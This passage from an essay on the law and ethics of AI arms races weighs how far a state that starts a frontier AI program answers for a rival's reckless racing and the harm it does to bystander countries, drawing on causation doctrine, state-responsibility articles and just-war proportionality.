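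Druzin and colleagues' argument avoids one difficulty with the climate analogy, because it does not depend on scientists agreeing on the probability of disaster. They cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That would be enough to put an informed government on notice. But they acknowledge that lawyers still debate what the precautionary principle requires. The International Court of Justice uses the principle more modestly, as a guide to how careful states must be in carrying out their existing duties.

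If the argument succeeds, A and B have the same duty to regulate frontier AI. A would breach it by letting its laboratories take reckless risks, and B would breach it by cutting its safety tests to catch up. The duty would cover the dangerous conduct that race pressure produces, but would not by itself make it unlawful for A to give B a reason to hurry, and even a perfectly careful program in A could alarm B. To cover that pressure, the duty would have to require A to give some consideration to how other governments are likely to respond. The most natural basis for that requirement is a duty to cooperate. The court has recognized such a duty for protecting the environment because uncoordinated efforts by separate states may achieve little, which is at least as true of AI safety. A duty to cooperate might require A to share safety research or offer talks, but probably not to slow down.

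If prevention failed, someone would also have to pay for the damage. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) argues that cross-border harm is built into AI supply chains and that liability rules which stop at national borders are increasingly inadequate. Tran outlines a global system of compensation and accountability, but warns that geopolitical rivalry conflicts with the collective action it requires. Tran therefore treats the arms race mainly as an obstacle to compensating victims. A global compensation fund could help people in third countries without anyone first having to decide which rival started the race, though it could do little for them after a catastrophe that left nobody to pay compensation or receive it.

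## Does the rival's own choice remove the first state's responsibility?

What a government owes other countries when it chooses an AI program depends partly on whose conduct it must answer for. A compensation fund could pay the victims of a race without anyone deciding who was to blame, but governments choose their programs before any damage occurs. Suppose a bystander, country C, has no frontier AI program. Its people's well-being is 10 if nobody races, 7 if A races alone, and 5 if B responds by racing too. A answers for the first 3 points of loss, since its own program causes them. Responsibility for the other 2 is harder to assign, because B's officials chose the steps that caused that loss but would not have taken them if A had not raced.

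### The responding government's free choice

The case for leaving the last 2 points entirely to B starts in criminal law. The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that when a second person acts freely, deliberately and with full information, the first is normally no longer responsible for what follows. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article in the Cambridge Law Journal, traces this to the idea that an act governed by one person's will can't also be someone else's. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the rule when a man died after injecting himself with heroin. It held that the supplier had not caused the death, because the user was an informed adult who could have decided not to inject. The rule also matches how people ordinarily think about causes, and Summers's *Commonsense Causation in the Law* finds good support for it in experimental psychology.

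This rule fits a government better than it fits a heroin user. A government has ministries, advisers and usually months to decide, and if it cuts its safety tests, its own officials, not its rival's, give the order. Letting B pass the blame to A also raises a practical worry. A would then pass it to whoever had alarmed A, and each side would try to prove that the other moved first. A government that expects to be excused has less reason to be careful.

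The philosopher Bernard Williams made a moral version of the argument in 1973 while attacking utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. According to Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2019), he objected that the theory makes us responsible for too much, including what other people do. In his best-known example, an army captain will shoot twenty prisoners unless a visitor named Jim shoots one of them. If Jim refuses, all twenty die, but Williams thought it misleading to say that Jim killed them through the captain. The deaths would serve the captain's purposes, not Jim's. Similarly, B's shorter tests serve B's purpose of catching up, and A may well have preferred that B keep the longer ones.

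This helps A less than it seems to, because Williams also thought that Jim should probably shoot. A person can have a strong reason to prevent something that someone else would do. A government that accepts Williams's argument could therefore say that B's racing is B's act, but it would still have to count the danger to C as a reason against its own program.

### When a choice is less than free

Hart and Honoré's rule covers only free choices, not every choice made knowingly. The criminal lawyer Glanville Williams, who defended the rule in 1989, made an exception for people acting under intimidation, or under other pressure that the first person's conduct had caused. Race pressure could fall under that exception. In the earlier example of countries A and B, B could still choose whether to race, but A's program left B worse off either way.

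*Novus Actus and Beyond* argues that courts don't really follow the rule. When a gunman uses someone as a shield and a police officer fires at him and kills that person, the officer acts deliberately and may be liable for negligence, but the gunman is still responsible for the death. The article argues instead for the philosopher Joel Feinberg's approach, which is to ask how predictable the second person's reaction was and how strong a push it took to produce it.

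In one recent English case, a woman poured acid over her former partner, leaving him disabled and in constant pain. He waited while doctors thought he might improve, and when they ruled that out, he asked for euthanasia in Belgium, where it is legal. His decision was deliberate and informed. The article still holds the attacker responsible for his death, because only an overwhelming injury could have led him to choose it. The jury convicted her of causing grievous bodily harm but not of murder, which suggests that people can easily disagree about responsibility even when the pressure on the person choosing is extreme.

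By Feinberg's standard, A's responsibility depends on how alarming its program is and how easily B is alarmed. If B abandons its tests because A releases a slightly better chatbot, B's own tendency to be alarmed explains most of that choice. If A declares that it is building a system to dominate every other state, nearly any government would hurry in response, so A's conduct explains much more of what B does. A also cannot claim surprise if its own officials predicted the reaction, as Robert McNamara did in 1967 just before he announced a missile defense.

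However, foreseeing B's response can't be enough to make A responsible for it. A's officials can also foresee that a successful car industry will lead B to subsidize its own, and nobody thinks A must answer for B's subsidies. A British traffic case suggests that A's conduct must also be at fault. An uninsured man without a license was driving carefully when an exhausted driver high on heroin swerved into his path and died. The Supreme Court held that the uninsured man had not caused the death, because there was nothing wrong with the way he drove. By analogy, A would answer for running its program in a reckless or threatening way, but not simply for having one. The analogy is a little generous to A, since the man had no warning of the other car, while A has usually been watching B for years.

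### What the law counts as coercion

In international law, responsibility rarely passes from the state that acts to the state that pressed it to act. The main rule is Article 18 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which are separate from its articles on preventing harm across borders. If one state coerces another into an act that would otherwise be wrongful, and knows the circumstances, it is responsible for that act. The commission's commentary, which the United Nations reprints, sets a very high bar:

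- The coerced state must have "no effective choice but to comply". Pressure that only makes an obligation "more difficult or onerous" to keep is not enough.
- The coercing state must force the very act that is wrongful.
- Serious economic pressure can count, but only if it leaves the other state no possibility of keeping its obligation.

Race pressure falls well short of coercion under Article 18. B can keep testing its models, even if testing slows it down. A does not demand that B cut its tests, and usually doesn't want it to. Even export controls that leave B short of chips don't prevent it from testing the models it can still train. Article 18 also presupposes that B's racing would breach a legal duty it owes C, which is uncertain.

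Weaker kinds of influence transfer even less responsibility to the first state. Under Article 17, a state answers for another state's conduct if it directs and controls that conduct, but the commentary excludes "mere incitement or suggestion". The state that receives the direction cannot use superior orders as a defense and should refuse to comply. Under Article 19, one state's responsibility for pressing another does not by itself cancel the responsibility of the state that acted.

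Governments have seldom tested these rules. During the First World War, as Germany prepared to invade Romania, the Romanian government ordered the destruction of an American company's oil facilities. The United States brought its claim to Britain, arguing that Britain had compelled a weaker ally to do it. Britain replied that it had offered only "persuasion and good counsel". Neither government disputed that a state must answer for what it compels another to do, but they disagreed about whether Britain had compelled Romania. If it is debatable whether a great power's wartime demands on a threatened ally count as compulsion, a rival's lead in AI is unlikely to count.

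Fry (2007), in *Coercion, Causation, and the Fictional Elements of Indirect State Responsibility*, considers Article 18 largely theoretical and would remove it. One of his objections is that a state with no choice has an excuse and so has done nothing wrong, which leaves no wrongful act for the coercing state to answer for. The commission's answer is that without the rule, the injured country might have nobody to claim against. Fry also quotes the jurist F. de Martens, who wrote in 1883 that a state should answer for its actions only "in proportion to" its freedom. A sliding scale would suit race pressure much better than Article 18, which depends only on whether B had any choice at all.

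So B cannot transfer its legal responsibility to A. But A might still bear some moral responsibility of its own, without reducing B's.

### Harm that passes through an enemy's decision

Philosophers of war have long argued about this kind of shared responsibility, because armies often provoke their enemies into killing people. A just war must be proportionate, meaning that the harm it does must not be excessive compared with the good it achieves. Philosophers disagree about whether that harm includes what the enemy does in response.

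In *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005), Hurka describes a hypothetical arms race. Suppose our eastern neighbor attacks us. If we defend ourselves successfully, our western neighbor will see how useful an army can be and enlarge its own. The country beyond it will do the same, and eventually the two will go to war. Hurka thinks nobody would condemn us for resisting the attack, even if we knew this would happen. Many people would say the later war is the responsibility of the countries that fight it.

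Hurka rejects a general rule that states may give no weight to harms caused by another state's wrongful choice. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 gave NATO a just cause for war. If NATO had fought and the Soviet Union had replied with nuclear weapons, the Soviet decision would have been wrong, but it is very hard to believe that NATO could have ignored those deaths when deciding whether to fight. Hurka considers giving such harms full or reduced weight, but leaves the choice open because he finds no decisive argument and people's intuitions conflict.

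One of the intermediate rules he discusses fits AI quite well. It reduces our responsibility when the victims themselves make the intervening choice, or when an intervening choice only changes how much harm our act does without starting a new harmful process. If B neglects to repair software that A's models can break into, it lets the damage from A's program grow, and A can claim reduced responsibility. If B launches a dangerous program of its own, it starts a new process, much as a Soviet nuclear strike would have done. A then gets no reduction for C's losses. A may get one for losses that B's officials bring on themselves, but hardly for those of B's citizens, who had little say.

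McMahan, in *Proportionality in the Afghanistan War* (2011), leans toward giving full weight to deaths that we provoke the enemy into causing. He imagines two equally effective ways to achieve a just aim. One would directly kill some innocent people as a side effect. The other would kill nobody directly but would provoke the enemy into killing a larger number. If provoked deaths counted for less, we might have to choose the second, but McMahan thinks we should choose whichever kills the fewest. The example is strong against a large discount but weaker against a small one, since taking 10 percent off the provoked deaths would reverse the choice only when the two numbers were close.

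Giving full weight to the harms we provoke others to cause rewards blackmail. McMahan describes an evil person who can kill millions by pressing a button and will do so whenever anyone opposes him. If we must count those deaths in full, resisting him is always wrong. B could similarly announce that it will abandon its safety tests whenever A releases a stronger model. McMahan replies that scrupulous people can't entirely escape this weakness, because the only view that removes it gives provoked harms no weight, and that view is worse. On that view, you could stop a mugger from taking your wallet even if you knew he would react by killing bystanders. McMahan adds that defying a blackmailer may discourage later blackmail, which counts in favor of defiance.

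The philosopher Ned Dobos applies the worry about provocation to peacetime. In UNSW's *Ethics, Security and the War Machine* (2020), an article about his book of that name, he says that armed forces meant to deter an attack may provoke one, because a frightened enemy may attack "not despite our armed forces, but because of them". He concludes that asking whether to have a military is at least as important as asking when to use it. Race pressure gives a similar reason to doubt an AI program that officials justify as protection.

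In *War, Duties to Protect, and Military Abolitionism*, Fabre answers that people who will have a duty to protect others later have a duty to prepare now, as someone who expects to find a child drowning ought to learn to swim. The risk of provoking an attack counts against having an army only to the extent that such an attack is likely, and she suspects that for many countries it is unlikely. But she adds that nobody may prepare in ways that impose burdens on third parties that they can't reasonably be expected to bear. Her argument would therefore permit A's program if B were unlikely to overreact or if the danger to C were modest. It gives much less support to a government whose own experts expect a reckless response and a global disaster.

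### Who answers for the last two points

For country C, the three views give these results.

| Weight for harm that passes through B's decision | A answers for | B answers for |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 |
| Half | 4 | 2 |
| Full | 5 | 2 |

With full weight, A and B together answer for 7 points although C lost only 5. The total can exceed the loss because, as Bazargan (2012) points out in *Proportionality, Territorial Occupation, and Enabled Terrorism*, responsibility is not zero-sum, so the same deaths can count in full against both the people who did the killing and the people who provoked it. Compensation, however, should not exceed the 5 points C lost, so A and B would have to divide that amount between them.

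B's figure stays at 2, however large A's share is. If A later speeds up again because of B, B may acquire a share in what A does next.

Giving no weight to B's response is the hardest of these positions to defend. Bazargan imagines that we can save ten people either by killing one innocent person or by provoking someone else to kill a million. If provoked deaths don't count, we must provoke the million killings. But he also doubts that provoked deaths should always count in full, because the Allies might then have had no right to fight Nazi Germany, given how many people the Nazis killed during the war.

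Bazargan argues that the weight a government should give to harms it enables others to commit depends on whom it has undertaken to protect. He imagines police who could stop a serial killer by arming and releasing a less prolific murderer who hates him. This might save lives, but the police can't discount the released murderer's crimes as somebody else's doing, because preventing such crimes is their job. An explicit promise to protect people has the same effect. Bazargan applies this to armies occupying foreign territory, arguing that whoever governs a population owes it basic protection.

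If he is right, A's government must count in full any danger to its own citizens from B's response, and cannot tell its voters that B would be to blame. It must also count danger to C in full if A has promised to defend C. A could give less weight only to the danger to strangers, who have the least influence over what A does.

### "They would race anyway"

The usual defense of the first state is that its rival would have raced whatever it did. If this is true, A did not cause the last 2 points. Let q₁ be the chance that B races if A does, q₀ the chance that B races if A holds back, and w the weight for provoked harm, from 0 to 1. Suppose also that B's program costs C 2 points whether or not A has one. Then A answers, on average, for

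3 + 2w(q₁ − q₀)

If B is certain to race after A does, and has a 60 percent chance of racing otherwise, A answers for 3.8 points of harm at full weight and 3.4 at half weight. If B would certainly have raced anyway, A answers at any weight for only the 3 points from its own program. The defense that B made its own choice can therefore reduce A's share of the harm from B's program, but not A's responsibility for those 3 points.

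To cover those as well, A needs the stronger claim that its program makes B's less dangerous. Suppose B, racing alone, would be so careless that it would leave C at 4. If C is at 5 when both race, A's program has made C better off. People who want a responsible country to win the race are making this kind of claim. It requires evidence that A will use its lead to improve safety and that the contest won't make B even more careless. In many of the formal models, a close contest does make B more careless.

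Another of Bernard Williams's examples shows why the defense conflicts with the argument from free choice. George, an unemployed chemist, is offered work on chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will push the research in more dangerous directions. Williams argued that George does not have to treat the other chemist's work as his own. If that is right, A is not answerable for what B does, whether A races or holds back. A government that avoids blame by calling B's decision B's own can't then justify racing by claiming a responsibility to prevent that decision. It can still say that it must protect its people from B, but that is a claim of self-defense and needs proof of a threat.

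The defense also fails as a general excuse because both sides use it. Each government says it races only because the other would race anyway, but the two claims can't both be true. If A would hold back once B did, B is wrong to say that A would race anyway.

| | B would hold back if A did | B would race anyway |
|---|---|---|
| **A would hold back if B did** | Neither has the excuse, and an agreement could have stopped the race | A has the excuse, B does not |
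| **A would race anyway** | B has the excuse, A does not | Neither is racing because of the other, so each answers for its own program |

In the top left cell, both governments may sincerely believe the excuse. Each has misjudged the other, as in a failed stag hunt, and how much blame each deserves depends on how hard it tried to judge the other correctly.

We can test whether the first state's program drove the rival's choice by looking at what the rival did before the first state moved and when the first state eased off. McMahan applied a similar test to the claim that the American war in Afghanistan was keeping child mortality high. He doubted that the war explained the rate, because the rate had stayed essentially unchanged. He also noted that if Taliban rule had kept the rate high earlier, the war had replaced one cause with another, and the same number of children would probably have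 died without it.

In AI, this kind of evidence supports the defense better for China's drive to make its own chips than for a Chinese race to superintelligence. The chip drive began years before the American controls, and there is little sign of a superintelligence race. The Soviet biological weapons program shows that a rival may carry on after the other side stops, though Moscow apparently did not believe that the Americans had stopped. A government with no evidence either way should not set q₀ at 100 percent just because that figure suits it. A rival that would have acted anyway would often have done so later or more slowly, in which case A is still responsible for speeding it up.

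### Exaggeration, self-defense and refused talks

If A's officials exaggerate B's program to win support for their own, they cannot claim an honest mistake, and they have helped to invent the claim that B would race anyway. If they instead exaggerate A's own strength, as Khrushchev did with Soviet missiles, B's response is not an informed choice, so even Hart and Honoré's rule would not clear A.

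In an English murder case, a man secretly drugged his victim for months to make him think he was losing his mind, then encouraged him to drink large amounts of whisky, hoping it would kill him. The victim knew what he was drinking, but the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction. *Novus Actus and Beyond* calls the court's reasoning strained but the result right, because the killer had worked so long to get the victim to drink and meant the drinking to be fatal. A government that set out to frighten a rival into a ruinous race would be in a similar position. Most exaggeration about AI is probably aimed at voters or investors and alarms foreign governments only by accident, which is closer to recklessness. The rival also has intelligence agencies, and is at fault if it does not use them to check the claims.

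A can justify more when it acts in self-defense. Hurka thinks the objection that a war will cause further violence elsewhere is much weaker against a country under attack than against an outsider who intervenes. But a rival does not attack anyone merely by being ahead in AI. Hurka says that weapons an enemy might use someday are not enough to justify war, and on this view Israel's 1981 raid on an Iraqi reactor was wrong. Training a model needs less justification than bombing a reactor, so a serious threat short of an attack could be enough to justify the training.

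C is a bystander that threatens nobody, so the harm to it still limits what A may do. McMahan holds that harm to innocent people is never proportionate if it exceeds the harm it prevents. Suppose that A and C have equal populations and that A's program spares A's people a loss of 4 points. If A counts only the damage from its own program, C's loss is 3 points, which is within the limit. If A also counts half of B's contribution, the loss is 4, exactly at the limit. If A counts all of it, the loss is 5 and the program is wrong. Whether A may have the program can therefore depend on how much weight it gives to B's response.

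Refusing to talk weakens A's position further. Hurka argues that a war is disproportionate if diplomacy could achieve the same goods, even if the war would have been acceptable with no alternative. A government need not negotiate forever, but it has to judge talks by what they might achieve, how likely they are to succeed, and what it would lose if they failed. If an agreement would have given A the same protection while reducing C's loss to 1 point, A could not justify the rest of C's loss as self-defense. By turning down a serious offer, A would also have lost its best chance to learn whether B would race anyway. If B refuses instead, B's complaint against A is weaker, but C's is as strong as before.

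### What each state owes

If B alone is responsible for how it reacts to A's program, A's duties are limited to the program itself. A must test its models, protect them from theft, and answer for accidents, but it may ignore B's reaction even when that reaction is easy to predict.

If A bears a reduced share of the responsibility, it must also forecast how B will respond and avoid alarming B needlessly when it can do so with little sacrifice. It might explain what a new system is for, tell B about large training runs in advance, or stop its officials from talking about permanent dominance. It would not have to give up an important project because B might overreact.

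If A bears a full share of the responsibility, it must treat the extra danger from B's program as if it came from A's own laboratories. A might then have to delay a model that is safe in itself, if releasing it would lead B to skip its tests. A would also have to consider whether B was threatening to be reckless to win that delay, and whether giving in would encourage B to make the same threat again.

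Fabre adds that if a government expects its policies to do wrongful harm and will not change them, it must prepare in advance to repair that harm. For A, this could mean paying for safety research that every country can use, or helping C protect its hospitals and power grid before a dangerous model spreads.

B's duties hardly depend on which view is right, because B is responsible for its 2 points under all of them. It should check the threat before reacting, and try defensive steps, such as repairing its software, before it shortens any tests. It should also tell A what it would do if A slowed down, since A can't respond to an offer it doesn't know about. If A wronged B, B may complain to A and ask for compensation, but it may not pass the danger on to C. Real coercion would excuse more, as it does in law. Even then, a government forced to cut precautions can usually choose which ones, and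 it should keep those that protect people outside the race.
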